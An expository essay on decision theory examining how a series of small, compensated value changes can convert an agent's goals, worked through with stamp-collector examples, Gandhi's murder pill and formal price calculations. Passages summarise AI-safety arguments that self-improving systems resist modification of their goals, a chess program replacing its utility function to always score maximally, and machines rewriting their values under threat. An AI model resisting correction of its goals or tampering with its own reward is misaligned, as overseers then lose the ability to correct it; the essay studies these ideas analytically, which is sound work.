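# How a chain of small trades can replace an agent's goals

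## Why an agent protects its goals and what it would charge to change them

An agent that would refuse to have its goals replaced outright may accept a small change to them in return for a benefit. It then judges a second offer by its slightly changed goals and accepts that one too. After enough of these trades, it pursues something it would have rejected at the start, even though every deal looked good to it when it agreed. In a simple version, a collector begins by caring only about stamps and ends by caring only about pens. This is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. Much of the discussion comes from writers on artificial intelligence, since people can edit software and software may learn to edit itself.

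The puzzle depends on two claims about a single offer to change an agent's goals. The agent normally has a reason to keep its goals, but a large enough payment can outweigh that reason.

### Beliefs and values

An agent, for these purposes, is anything that chooses among actions in order to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Its *utility function* is a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent values them. Since the agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, it multiplies the score of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results:

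expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action × utility of the outcome)

It then picks the action with the highest total. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a common reason for modeling capable systems this way in a March 2008 lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He appealed to a theorem from economics on which an agent that does not behave as if it maximizes expected utility can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. The theorem assumes consistent preferences, which real people often lack, so the model is an idealization.

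Suppose a stamp collector scores one point per stamp. It can bid on an auction lot that has an even chance of containing 30 genuine stamps or none, or it can buy 12 stamps from a shop. The auction is worth 15 points in expectation and the shop 12, so it bids. Then it learns that the auctioneer has sold forgeries before, and it lowers the chance of a genuine lot to 30 percent. The auction is now worth 9 points, so the collector goes to the shop. Its behavior has changed because its beliefs have, but it still values each stamp at one point. A *value change* alters the utility function. If someone rewired the collector to score one point per pen and nothing per stamp, it would ignore both the auction and the shop, whatever it learned about forgeries.

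From outside, a change in an agent's goals can be hard to distinguish from a change in its instrumental values, the things it wants for the sake of something else. In the discussion under Stuart Armstrong's *Proper value learning through indifference* (2014), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader gave the example of a man who grows more conservative with age. He may always have acted for his own benefit, and conservative policies may now serve him better because he has money and a family. In that case, only his instrumental values have changed. A rough test is whether the younger man, given the older man's information and circumstances, would make the same choices. If he would, his utility function has not changed.

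An agent has little reason to resist accurate information. Except in strategic cases where others react to what it knows, better probabilities help it choose actions that are better by its current scores. A value change doesn't help in this way because it changes the scores themselves.

### The argument for goal preservation

Suppose someone offers to turn the stamp collector into a pen collector for free. The collector judges the offer by its present utility function, the only standard it has. It forecasts one future in which it keeps spending its time and money on stamps, and another in which it spends them on pens. The second future contains fewer stamps, so it scores lower, and the collector declines. The extra pens don't raise the score, and neither does the later agent's satisfaction with them, because the present function depends only on the number of stamps. LessWrong's reference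 article *Corrigibility*, on agents that let people correct them, gives nearly the same example, with bottle caps in place of pens.

The best-known illustration is Eliezer Yudkowsky's story of Gandhi and the murder pill, told in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010). Someone offers Gandhi a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. He does not want to kill people and can foresee what he would do after taking the pill, so he will probably refuse. Yudkowsky and colleagues apply the same reasoning to machines and conclude that most utility functions should be stable when an AI reflects on them, provided it can correctly predict the results of modifying itself.

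The general claim is older than that paper. By about 2006 Yudkowsky was arguing that the ability to rewrite its own code would not give an AI a motive to change its motives. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, published in February 2008, argues that the pressure to act as a rational economic agent will lead almost all self-improving systems to protect their utility functions from modification. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. In the lecture, Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against its original goal, which is worse than failing to achieve it.

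In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro describes a robot that wants to win as many chess games as possible against good players. Someone tries to make it value checkers as well. The robot resists, even though it would still value chess, because playing checkers would leave it less time for chess. So the argument covers partial changes as well as complete ones, but the amount the agent expects to lose differs.

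The argument assumes that the agent can foresee what a modification will do. An agent that can't may end up with a new goal without ever having preferred it. Formal models of self-modifying agents depend on much the same condition. The argument also assumes that the agent's utility function scores the state of the world. Omohundro contrasts a robot that wants to win chess games with one that wants the largest possible number in the internal register where it records its wins. The second robot can increase the number and never play again. Similarly, an agent whose only aim was to be satisfied, by whatever standard it held later, might welcome a switch to goals that are easier to satisfy.

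People disagree about how strong this tendency is across goals in general. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports an argument by the philosopher Gallow that if we pick an agent's basic desires at random, decision theory yields only biases toward particular choices, not guarantees. He still finds a bias toward preserving one's desires. The stamp collector example does not depend on that debate, because the agent's goal is known and, given that goal, the loss of stamps follows directly from the forecast. *The Veto Variable* similarly argues that if a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down early reduces how much of the goal is achieved, whatever is true of agents in general.

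The argument applies less well to people. Another reader of Armstrong's post remarked that many of us expect our values at 80 to be rather different from those we held at 18, and are neither eager for the change nor alarmed by it. Some of that expected change may be in circumstances rather than values, as with the aging conservative. Some people may also care about living by whatever values they come to hold. They aren't much like stamp collectors, and the argument gives them less reason to resist a change in their values.

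### The price of a value change

The collector refused a free conversion because it would end up with fewer stamps. If the offer came with enough stamps to make up for the loss, the collector would no longer object.

Armstrong explains the arithmetic with a charity example. A donor gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation, and an acquaintance would like the money to go to Oxfam. The donor first offers to switch if he gives £10 to the malaria charity in her place, but £9 would be enough. She values a donation to Oxfam at about a tenth of the same sum given to the malaria charity, so her £10 to Oxfam is worth as much to her as £1 given to the malaria charity. If he gives £9, she ends up where she began, with 9 + 1 = 10. If he gives the full £10, she comes out £1 ahead. Armstrong compares this to hiring someone away from a job, where the new employer has to cover only the difference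 in value between the two jobs.

The donor changes only what she does. Armstrong then asks what would happen if it were possible to buy a change in what someone values, and answers that the same calculation applies. The *price of a value change* is the smallest benefit that leaves an agent, by its present values, no worse off for accepting the change. For an agent with utility function *u* and a proposed replacement *w*:

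price = (expected value of *u* if the agent keeps *u*) − (expected value of *u* if the agent switches to *w*)

Both terms measure outcomes by *u*, so the new function matters only through its effect on what the agent will do. In one of Armstrong's test cases, *w* is the same as *u* except that every outcome scores 10 points less. An agent with either function ranks its options the same way and acts the same way, so the two terms are equal and the price is zero. Armstrong uses the price to build an indifference method, which compensates an agent for a value change so that it neither seeks nor resists the change.

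What about Gandhi? Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) retells the story with a bribe: Gandhi turns down the murder pill even for $1 million. Armstrong, on the other hand, holds that there is a price at which Gandhi should accept, namely the difference, by his current values, between the expected effects of Gandhi as he is and the expected effects of Gandhi as a murderer. The two accounts are compatible if a million is simply too little. Say that a million dollars given to a good charity saves 100 lives and that the murderer would kill 1,000 people. Gandhi's price is then $10 million, and he is right to refuse a tenth of it. (The charity had better receive the money before he takes the pill, since the murderer may have other plans for it.)

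Many readers will feel that this calculation misses what is admirable about Gandhi. Perhaps he thinks that he must not become a killer, whatever good might come of it. An agent with such an absolute prohibition has no finite price, so the calculation does not apply to it. Armstrong restricts his claim to consequentialists, agents that judge a choice entirely by its expected results. Everything that follows about buying an agent's goals assumes that its values permit the trade, so it does not apply to an agent that refuses to trade some of its values at any price.

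Agents that do trade can accept surprisingly little to change their values, because the amount depends on what they would achieve by keeping them, which is sometimes very little. Omohundro suggests that a system that had become very poor might accept payment to adopt a marketer's products as one of its goals, and that a defeated military system would rather have its goals modified, with some of the original ones left in place, than be destroyed. Similarly, if a stamp collector would be destroyed for refusing and could collect no more stamps, it does better to become an agent that still cares somewhat about stamps.

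The price can also be negative, meaning the agent would pay for the change. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2010 Gandhi paper, with one such case. An agent adds to its utility function a taste for revenge, even at its own expense, and lets others see the change, which deters them from harming it. Suppose thieves would otherwise take 20 of a collector's 100 stamps, and the visible threat of revenge would stop them all. The price of acquiring the taste is 80 − 100 = −20, so the collector would give up to 20 stamps to have it. Even Gandhi's price could be negative. The LessWrong user erratio imagines that Gandhi is the only person able to kill a researcher who is about to complete a disastrous AI. If the pill made murder seem acceptable to him and left his other values unchanged, taking it might prevent far more deaths than it caused, and a Gandhi who cared only about the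 number of deaths would then want it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the same comparison. It uses an agent's present goal to evaluate two futures, one in which that goal has changed and one in which it survives. To test whether a goal gives an agent a reason to tamper with itself, one caps the value of the changed future at the value of the unchanged one, so that a change can never count as an improvement, and checks whether the agent's best actions stay the same. If they differ, the agent expected to gain from a change, which means that some change open to it had a negative price in the terms used above.

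### One large offer

The stamp collector cares only about stamps, values each at one point, and expects to make 100 if left alone. A buyer proposes to turn it into a collector that cares only about pens. Its successor would spend all its effort on pens and make no stamps, so the price is 100 − 0 = 100 stamps.

The collector refuses 99 stamps, is indifferent at 100, and accepts 101, because by its present count it comes out one stamp ahead. The buyer has to offer something the collector values now, so a thousand pens would not persuade it, even if its successor would want them. The stamps must also be safe from that successor, which would be willing to pulp them. A buyer who wants to change the collector's goal in a single trade therefore has to supply at least as many stamps as the change will prevent the collector from making.

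## From stamps to pens in small steps, with numbers

A buyer who does not have 100 stamps can try changing the collector's values a little at a time. Each offer then goes to an agent whose values differ slightly from the last one's, and the later agents may ask for much less.

### Gandhi and the one-percent pills

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* continues the story of Gandhi, who has just refused $1 million to take a pill that would make him a murderer. He is now offered $1 million to take a pill that would make him only 1 percent less reluctant to murder. He would still be a pacifist who is unlikely to kill anybody, and a charity could save lives with the money, so he accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

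Perhaps the original Gandhi would settle on five pills, because below 95 percent of his pacifism he could no longer be sure of acting as a pacifist. But 95%-Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism. He still doesn't want to become a murderer, but 90 percent doesn't seem so bad to him. Suppose every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor at most 5 points less pacifist than himself. Then 95%-Gandhi takes five pills to reach 90 percent, and 90%-Gandhi takes five more to reach 85. After twenty rounds in all, he has no reluctance left to murder, even though each Gandhi was comfortable with becoming the next.

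The first pill is close to a free million dollars, so it would be odd for Gandhi to refuse even that one. Alexander suggests a fence, a stopping point that Gandhi fixes in advance.

A *chain* is a sequence of offers like these, each pairing a small value change with a benefit. The *starting agent* has the values held before the first trade, and the *current agent* has the values held when a given offer arrives. In the story, the starting agent is Gandhi before he takes any pills, and the current agent is Gandhi when he is offered the next one.

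The story has no figures for what each Gandhi loses, and at a million dollars a pill the chain might not be a bad deal. A hundred pills bring in $100 million. At the earlier figure of 100 lives saved per million dollars, that money saves 10,000 lives, while the murderer kills 1,000 people, so an original Gandhi who counted only deaths should want to take all hundred pills. For the starting agent to lose, the payments have to be small as well as the steps. Whether small payments are enough depends on what the agent at each step charges, which is easier to work out for an agent with simpler values than Gandhi's.

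*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) tells a story about such agents. A machine that wants only paperclips forms an alliance with one that wants only thumbtacks. To make the alliance trustworthy, both rewrite their utility functions to give half weight to each item, and each expects to end up with more of what it originally wanted. Then they meet a powerful third machine that wants thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its values. Under their new values, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The paperclip machine now wants a universe without paperclips, after two voluntary changes that were each an improvement by the values it had at the time.

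Miller and colleagues also imagine a slower version, in which thousands of machines compete for scarce resources. Each can gain a slight advantage by replacing a bit of its original goal with values that make others treat it better. The rewards for these changes come from competition, so no single buyer plans the outcome. In the end, paperclips account for only a small percentage of what the former paperclip maximizer cares about.

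The two numerical examples below take the stamp collector through the same process. They differ in whether the collector wants only its favorite item or some of each.

### Case A: linear values

Suppose the collector can value both stamps and pens, in proportion to how many there are:

utility = w × stamps + (1 − w) × pens

Here w is the weight on stamps, a number between 0 and 1. A stamp and a pen take the same resources to make, and the collector has enough for 100 items. At w = 1 it is the pure stamp collector from before. At any weight above 0.5, a stamp is worth more than a pen, and the hundredth stamp is worth as much as the first, so the collector makes 100 stamps and no pens. Below 0.5, it makes 100 pens and no stamps.

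Suppose a collector gives stamps a weight of 0.51 and pens a weight of 0.49. It makes 100 stamps, which it scores at 51. A buyer offers to change its weights to 0.49 for stamps and 0.51 for pens. Its successor would then make 100 pens, which the collector scores at 49 by its present weights, so it would lose 2 units. Each stamp is worth 0.51 units to the collector, so about 4 stamps would make up the loss. The pure stamp collector wanted 100 stamps for the same change in behavior.

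The buyer still has to move the pure stamp collector from a weight of 1 to 0.51. The collector will accept a token payment for this, because it makes 100 stamps at either weight and so expects to lose none. Moving from 0.49 to 0 also takes only a token payment, because the collector makes 100 pens at either weight. The buyer therefore needs only three trades, from 1 to 0.51, from 0.51 to 0.49 and from 0.49 to 0, and pays about 4 stamps in all in exchange for the 100 stamps the starting agent would have made.

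More generally, a collector with weight w above one half asks for 100 × (2 − 1/w) stamps in return for switching to pens. That is 67 stamps at a weight of 0.75, 33 at 0.6, 4 at 0.51 and less than half a stamp at 0.501. The buyer can get the switch without giving any stamps if it stops at a weight of exactly 0.5 and the collector keeps making stamps there out of habit. Moving from 0.51 to 0.5 then doesn't change what the collector makes, and moving from 0.5 to 0.49 replaces 100 stamps with 100 pens when the collector considers them equally good.

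Case A may look rigged because the collector's behavior changes completely at a single point, where it is almost indifferent between stamps and pens. Most of the weight change has no effect on its behavior, so the collector has no reason to charge for it. An agent that wants some of each item would have to give up some stamps at every step, and one might expect it to charge for every step.

### Case B: diminishing returns

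Now let the collector's utility be

utility = w ln(stamps) + (1 − w) ln(pens)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the number of stamps adds the same amount to the score whether the collector starts with ten or with a thousand, so each extra stamp is worth less than the one before. To keep the small shares in whole numbers, give the collector resources for 10,000 items this time, and again let stamps and pens cost the same.

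One more stamp adds about w/stamps to the score, and one more pen adds about (1 − w)/pens. The collector shifts resources toward whichever adds more until one more stamp adds as much as one more pen. It then spends a share w of its resources on stamps and 1 − w on pens. With w = 0.99, it makes 9,900 stamps and 100 pens.

If a buyer moves the weight from w to w′, the successor will spend a share w′ on stamps. Subtracting the score of the new division from the score of the old one, both by the collector's present weights, gives the price:

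price = w ln(w/w′) + (1 − w) ln((1 − w)/(1 − w′))

Statisticians call this expression relative entropy and use it to measure how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it measures the extra resources the collector needs. If resources grow by some factor and the division stays the same, both stamps and pens grow by that factor, and the score rises by the logarithm of that factor. A value of 0.1 therefore means that the buyer must multiply the collector's resources by e^0.1, or about 1.105, an increase of 10.5 percent.

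Suppose the buyer wants to go from 0.99 to 0.01 in a single trade. The price is 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.50, so the collector needs about 90 times its present resources. With resources for about 903,000 items, a successor that spends 1 percent on stamps makes about 9,030 of them, nearly as many as the collector has now. The 894,000 pens make up for the shortfall in stamps.

The buyer can instead lower the weight on stamps by 0.01 at a time. The first trade lowers it from 0.99 to 0.98, so the collector's successor will divide 10,000 items into 9,800 stamps and 200 pens. The collector will accept this trade if the buyer increases its resources by about 0.31 percent, enough for 31 more items. After 98 such trades the weight is 0.01, and the buyer has increased the collector's resources by only 4.7 percent in total, or 470 items.

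| Number of equal steps | Size of each step | Total price (log resources) | Resources the buyer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 4.50 | 90 times as much as before |
| 2 | 0.49 | 2.25 | 9.5 times as much |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.45 | 57% more |
| 98 | 0.01 | 0.046 | 4.7% more |
| 980 | 0.001 | 0.0046 | 0.46% more |

For equal steps of size d from 0.99 to 0.01, the total price is exactly d × ln 99. Let f(w) = w ln w + (1 − w) ln(1 − w). The price of a step from w to w′ = w − d is then f(w) − f(w′) − d × ln(w′/(1 − w′)). Over all the steps, the f terms add up to f(0.99) − f(0.01), which is zero because f(w) = f(1 − w). In the remaining terms, w′ runs from 0.99 − d down to 0.01. The logarithm for each weight above one half cancels with that for its mirror image below, starting with 0.99 − d and 0.01 + d. Only 0.01 has no partner, and it contributes d × ln 99.

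After 98 trades, the collector has resources for 10,470 items and makes about 105 stamps and 10,365 pens. The starting agent, by its own weights, would value this only as much as having resources for 116 items and spending them its own way. For that agent, the result is equivalent to losing about 99 percent of the resources, even though each trade fully compensated the agent that made it.

### Why small steps cost so little

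At every point in Case B, the current agent has already divided its resources in the way that suits it best. One more pen is worth as much to it as the stamp it would give up, so a very small shift from stamps to pens makes almost no difference, just as a small step from the top of a hill barely changes your height. A large shift does disproportionately more harm, because each stamp the agent gives up is worth more to it than the last, while each extra pen is worth less.

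For a step of size d that is small compared with both w and 1 − w, the price is approximately

price ≈ d² / (2w(1 − w))

so it grows with the square of the step. From a weight of 0.5, a step of 0.1 costs about 0.0204 and a step of 0.01 costs about 0.0002. The second step is a tenth of the size and costs about a hundredth as much. A buyer who replaces one step with ten smaller ones makes ten payments, each about a hundredth as large, and so pays about a tenth of the original amount. By using enough steps, the buyer can make the total as small as it likes.

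The starting agent's loss doesn't shrink in this way because that agent judges every step by its original weight of 0.99. Each current agent begins a step with the mix of stamps and pens it likes best, but that mix is further and further from the one the starting agent likes best. When the weight goes from 0.50 to 0.49, a current agent with resources for 10,000 items asks for 2 more, whereas the starting agent would ask for about 200. For the step from 0.02 to 0.01, the current agent wants 0.39 percent more resources, whereas the starting agent would want almost twice as much as before, since the step halves the number of stamps. The trades still go ahead because only the current agent has to agree to them.

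In Case A the collector jumps from all stamps to all pens at the midpoint. The price of the step that crosses the midpoint is proportional to the step's size and does not follow the square law. Only one step in the chain crosses it, so here too the buyer can reduce the total price by taking smaller steps.

These are both instances of a more general result. Suppose a buyer replaces one utility function with another in n equal steps by blending them. After the first step, the agent's score for every outcome is (n − 1)/n times the old score plus 1/n times the new one, and so on until only the new score remains. As long as the payments don't change which plans are open to the agent,

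total price of n steps ≤ (price of the whole change at once + price of reversing it at once) ÷ n

where the price of reversing the change is what the final agent would charge to go back. The proof is short. At each step the current agent has a best plan and its successor has another. Take what the current agent loses when the successor's plan replaces its own, and add what the successor would lose if the first plan came back. The two agents' functions differ by only 1/n of the gap between the new scores and the old ones. The sum of their losses is therefore 1/n of the amount by which the successor's plan does better on that gap. Over the whole chain the plans in the middle cancel, leaving only the first and the last, and the difference between these on the gap is the sum of the two prices in brackets. The current agent's loss at each step is at most the sum for that step, so the total price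 cannot be more than the formula allows.

In Case A, a pure stamp collector charges 100 units to become a pure pen collector, and a pure pen collector charges the same to switch back. A chain of 1,000 blended steps between them therefore costs at most 0.2 units.

### When a small change is expensive

The general result is true only if both prices are finite and the buyer can divide the change as finely as it likes, and neither condition always holds.

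An absolute prohibition breaks the first condition, because the agent then has no finite price. Making the step smaller doesn't help the buyer. If Gandhi will not do anything that raises the chance of his killing someone, he will refuse even an increase of one in a billion.

Much depends on exactly what he prohibits, though. If he has an absolute rule against killing but treats swallowing a pill as an ordinary decision, he can accept payment to take a pill that removes the rule, without ever breaking it. Even the stricter Gandhi may be vulnerable. He might exchange his prohibition for a very strong but finite aversion to killing if he believes that a man with such an aversion would behave exactly as he does in every situation likely to come up. If he judges this change as though it were the last offer, he loses nothing by it, but afterward a large enough offer could outweigh his aversion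 to killing.

Changes to a threshold are harder to classify as small or large. Suppose a collector values only a complete set of 100 stamps and has resources for exactly 100 items. A buyer wants to change the collector's definition of a complete set to 99 stamps and give it a slight liking for pens. The collector's successor would then make 99 stamps and a pen. That outcome is worthless by the collector's present values, so the collector would charge the full value of the set. The change sounds small, but it raises the score of 99 stamps from zero to the maximum.

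*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a more surprising example, in which an agent learns a person's goals slightly wrong by treating something the person wants only as a means as an end. The agent waits in a common state until it can move to a stepping stone, where it loses one point per step. From there it can move to the goal, which is worth many points, and then it returns to the common state. The best policy is to keep repeating this cycle. But if the learned reward function gives the stepping stone even a twentieth of the goal's value, and the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough, the agent does best by that function if it stays on the stepping stone forever. By the person's true goals, it then averages −1 per step, the worst possible result.

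With the goal worth 100 points and an average wait of 1,000 steps, going around the stepping stone earns about 0.1 points per step. If the reward for the stepping stone changes from −1 to 5, staying there earns 5 per step by the new function and −1 by the old one. By the old function, this 6-point change takes the agent from the best available result to the worst. Six points is small compared with the goal's 100, but it is 60 times the 0.1 per step that was the most the agent could actually earn. This is a counterexample to the claim that a small change in values must have a small effect.

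The threshold does not stop a buyer who can divide the change further. Suppose the buyer gradually raises the reward for the stepping stone from −1. Until the reward reaches about 0.1, the agent keeps going around, so it loses nothing from these changes. An agent that gives the stepping stone 0.099 points per step still goes around, and one that gives it 0.101 stays there. By the first agent's measure, the switch loses less than 0.001 points per step. The buyer can then raise the reward to 5 without changing the agent's behavior. The agent ends up with the result it would originally have rated worst, in return for almost no payment. The same method works on an agent that values a complete set of stamps, if the buyer can make 99 stamps count for 1 percent of a full set, then 2 percent, and so on. Thresholds therefore protect an agent only when its values have to change in large jumps.

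The chain in Case B ended at a weight of 0.01 on stamps. Going from there to zero is a step of the same size as the others, but no increase in resources can make up for it. An agent with no weight on stamps makes none, however rich it becomes. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, an agent that still gives stamps any weight regards making none as infinitely bad.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves something similar in a model where a robot with limited resources pursues an objective that includes only some of the things a person cares about. If the process of pursuing this objective settles down, everything missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. As long as any of a missing item remains, the robot can give some of it up, use the freed resources for something in its objective, and score higher. In the paper's example, a recommendation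 system pursues advertising revenue and engagement quality, but its objective omits content diversity and community well-being. Total value to the designer rises at first, then falls as the system diverts resources from the two missing items.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving something to its minimum is not always a disaster. The loss grows without limit only if the minimum is low enough and, roughly speaking, no amount of the other items can make up to the person for an extreme shortage of one. Case B has this property because of the logarithm. Case A doesn't, and there the collector, having already stopped making stamps, can sell its last bit of interest in them for nothing.

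Even in Case B, an infinite price for the last step gives little protection, because the buyer can keep halving the weight instead of removing it. Going from 0.01 to 0.005 takes 0.19 percent more resources, and each later halving takes about half as much as the one before, so all the halvings together never take more than about 0.4 percent. After ten of them, the agent makes roughly one stamp for every 100,000 items. The infinite price also depends on how the buyer pays. If it pays in stamps that the successor can't sell or pulp, a collector with a weight of 0.01 and resources for 10,000 items will accept a weight of zero in exchange for 37 stamps. It accepts fewer than the 100 stamps it had been making because its successor will make 100 more pens instead, and the collector values pens too.

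### The premises

The argument that a series of small trades can replace an agent's goals has five premises:

1. The current agent judges each offer, and judges it by its own utility function.
2. A small enough change costs the current agent little.
3. Each offer includes a benefit that covers this cost.
4. The current agent ignores the offers that may come later.
5. The changes accumulate without limit.

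The collector already applied the first premise when it refused a free conversion, and Miller and colleagues adopt it as a rule for rational machines that can rewrite their goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens when an agent doesn't follow it. In the paper's model, each action includes both something the agent does in the world and a choice of its next utility function. The paper describes a chess-playing program that discovers a bug allowing it to replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score. If an agent rated its future by whatever function it would have then, it would make this replacement immediately, and a buyer would not need a chain of trades.

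Everitt and colleagues also prove a formal version of the argument for goal preservation, but their result doesn't rule out the stamp collector's trades. They assume that an agent's self-modifications affect what it observes in the world only through the actions that follow from them. A buyer who pays the agent for changing its values violates this assumption, so the result covers an agent that could change its goals for free, but not one that is offered payment to do so.

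Someone also has to want the change enough to offer resources for it, or circumstances have to reward it, as with the competing machines. Case B suggests that this requirement is weak, since half a percent more resources can be enough for a nearly complete conversion. But the buyer has to make many separate offers and change the agent's values precisely, and very small steps stop being worthwhile if each trade takes a fixed amount of resources to carry out.

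The changes accumulate only if nothing pulls the agent's values back toward where they began and the agent has no point at which it stops accepting offers. Gandhi has no such point in the story, because each new Gandhi is willing to go another 5 percent. The collector has none either, and it treats every offer as the last it will receive, which is called *naive choice*. This is why the pure stamp collector sees no harm in moving its weight from 1 to 0.51, even though it will then accept 4 stamps, rather than 100, to stop making stamps.

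## Whether an agent that expects further offers would still accept

Suppose that before the pure stamp collector lowers its weight on stamps to 0.51, it knows the buyer will return and give its successor about 4 stamps to stop making them. It then expects to end up with 4 stamps instead of 100, so it wants at least 96 for the first trade. The buyer has to give 100 stamps in all, the same as for a single large trade.

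Only the collector's forecast has changed, so the chain depends heavily on its fourth premise, that the current agent ignores any later offers.

### Three ways to deal with changing tastes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes cases in which a series of choices serves someone's concerns badly, although each choice seems to serve them well. Economists met such cases when they studied saving. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over some period and gives less weight to a pleasure the further away it is. In January she may prefer £110 in December to £100 in November, but when November comes, she may prefer the £100 at once. Strotz proved that she will continue to judge her plan the best only if she discounts the future at a constant rate, so that each extra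 month of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion.

People who discount in other ways will keep wanting to revise their plans. Those who don't notice this make plans and abandon them, and Strotz called them spendthrifts. Those who do notice may bind themselves in advance. Strotz chose to have his salary spread over twelve months rather than nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used. People who can't bind themselves can look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow."

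Tastes in Strotz's model change over time whatever the person does, whereas the stamp collector's change because it sells them. In the 1970s the economist Peter Hammond treated both kinds of change together, because in both a later self reverses an earlier self's preferences. The philosopher Edward McClennen later defended making a plan and sticking to it as another response.

Suppose a student would like to smoke for a year and then quit, but will want to continue once he has started. If he chooses naively, he starts because he expects to quit, and then keeps smoking. *Sophisticated choice* means predicting what one's later selves will do and choosing the best option given that prediction. A sophisticated student sees that he would not quit, so he never starts. *Resolute choice* means adopting a plan and keeping to it even when a later self would prefer not to. A resolute student smokes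 for a year and then quits, although by then he would rather continue.

Experiments have given different results on how common each type is. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* found that most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and that very few were sophisticated. Hey and Panaccione, in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, had subjects allocate a sum of money and found that most were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated and few were naive. So it would be unwise to assume that people facing a chain of offers will or won't look ahead.

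### Ten offers

The Case B collector, which wants some of each item, starts with a weight of 0.5 on stamps and resources for 10,000 items. A buyer visits ten times, each time offering resources for 3 more items if the collector will lower that weight by 0.01. If the collector refuses, the buyer repeats the offer on the next visit. The collector makes its stamps and pens after the last visit, so only the final weight and the total payment matter.

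The collector's loss from a change grows with the square of the change's size, so it loses about 2 items from one step, 8 from two and 18 from three. If *c* is the loss from one step, the loss from *k* steps is *c* × *k*². Each accepted offer also brings a benefit, *b*. Here *c* is 2 and *b* is 3. Nearly the same figures apply to later collectors, measured from their own weights. To a collector at 0.47, going down to 0.46 is a loss of about 2 items. The collector also gives full value to the resources its successors receive for accepting offers, since extra resources raise its score by the same amount however a successor divides them.

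A naive collector accepts all ten offers, because each gives it 3 items for a loss worth 2. It ends at a weight of 0.40 with 30 extra items. By its starting values, the ten steps together are a loss of about 2 × 10² = 200 items, so it is 170 items worse off than if it had refused everything.

A resolute collector decides before the first visit how many steps to take. One step is worth 3 − 2 = 1 item, and two are worth 6 − 8 = −2. It therefore accepts the first offer and refuses the other nine. After the first trade the collector is at 0.49, and accepting again would gain it an item by its values at that point, but it keeps to the plan.

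A sophisticated collector reasons backward from the tenth visit. Nothing follows that visit, so whoever receives the tenth offer accepts it if *b* is greater than *c*. On the ninth visit, the collector can predict this. If it accepts the ninth offer, its successor will accept the tenth, for a total of two steps. If it refuses, it will take only the last step itself. It compares

accept: 2*b* − 4*c*
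refuse: *b* − *c*

and accepts only if *b* is greater than 3*c*. Since 3 is less than 6, it refuses. On the eighth visit, it knows that whoever receives the ninth offer will refuse it and that whoever receives the tenth will accept. Accepting now would again lead to two steps, and refusing to one, so it refuses for the same reason. The reasoning runs back unchanged to the first visit. Whenever *b* lies between *c* and 3*c*, the collector accepts only the last offer. Here it ends one item better off.

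Larger benefits buy more steps. Suppose the collector expects *m* of the remaining offers to find a taker. That number doesn't depend on what it does now, because a successor will face the same figures. Accepting the present offer brings in *b* and raises the total cost from *c* × *m*² to *c* × (*m* + 1)², so the collector accepts if

*b* > (2*m* + 1) × *c*

With a benefit between 3*c* and 5*c*, the sophisticated collector takes two steps, both at the end, and with a benefit between 5*c* and 7*c* it takes three. In general, *K* steps require a benefit of more than (2*K* − 1) × *c*. The starting agent would choose the same number of steps if it could fix the number in advance, so the sophisticated collector takes as many steps as the resolute one, but takes them later.

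If the buyer pays the same amount for each of the ten steps, it has to pay more than 19 × 2 = 38 items each time, or over 380 in total. The naive collector would have accepted all ten steps for a little over 20 items, and making the whole change in a single trade would cost about 200. The buyer can pay less by starting just over 38 and lowering the payment on each visit, to 34, then 30, and finally 2. These payments add up to about 200, the same as the single trade, so the buyer saves nothing by dividing the change into small steps when the collector looks ahead to a known last offer.

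### When no offer is known to be the last

This reasoning works backward from the tenth and final visit. Suppose instead that after every visit there is a 90 percent chance of another. The collector at 0.5 then has no known final offer to reason back from. If it accepts, its successor at 0.49 will be in the same position but with different values.

Neither always refusing nor always accepting is the collector's best policy if it expects its successors to follow the same one. If it were sure that they would refuse whatever happened, it could accept one offer and gain an item. If it expects them to accept, there are nine more steps to come on average. By adding one more, the collector would lose about 2 × (2 × 9 + 1) = 38 items in exchange for 3, so it would do better to refuse.

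If later collectors take account of earlier trades, the collector can, for example, accept one offer and its successors then refuse. A successor would gain an item from a single trade, but it has a reason to refuse if it believes that accepting would lead the next collector to accept once more before the refusals resume. By the successor's own values, one trade gains 1 item and two trades lose 2. With a 90 percent chance of another offer, it expects 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.7 items from accepting, so it refuses.

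But the collector at 0.5 could believe the same thing about its own successor, and then it would refuse from the start. In both versions, every collector predicts correctly and makes its best choice given that prediction, but the starting agent gains an item in only one of them. Its values and the buyer's offers don't determine which version happens, so its choice depends on what it expects its successors to do.

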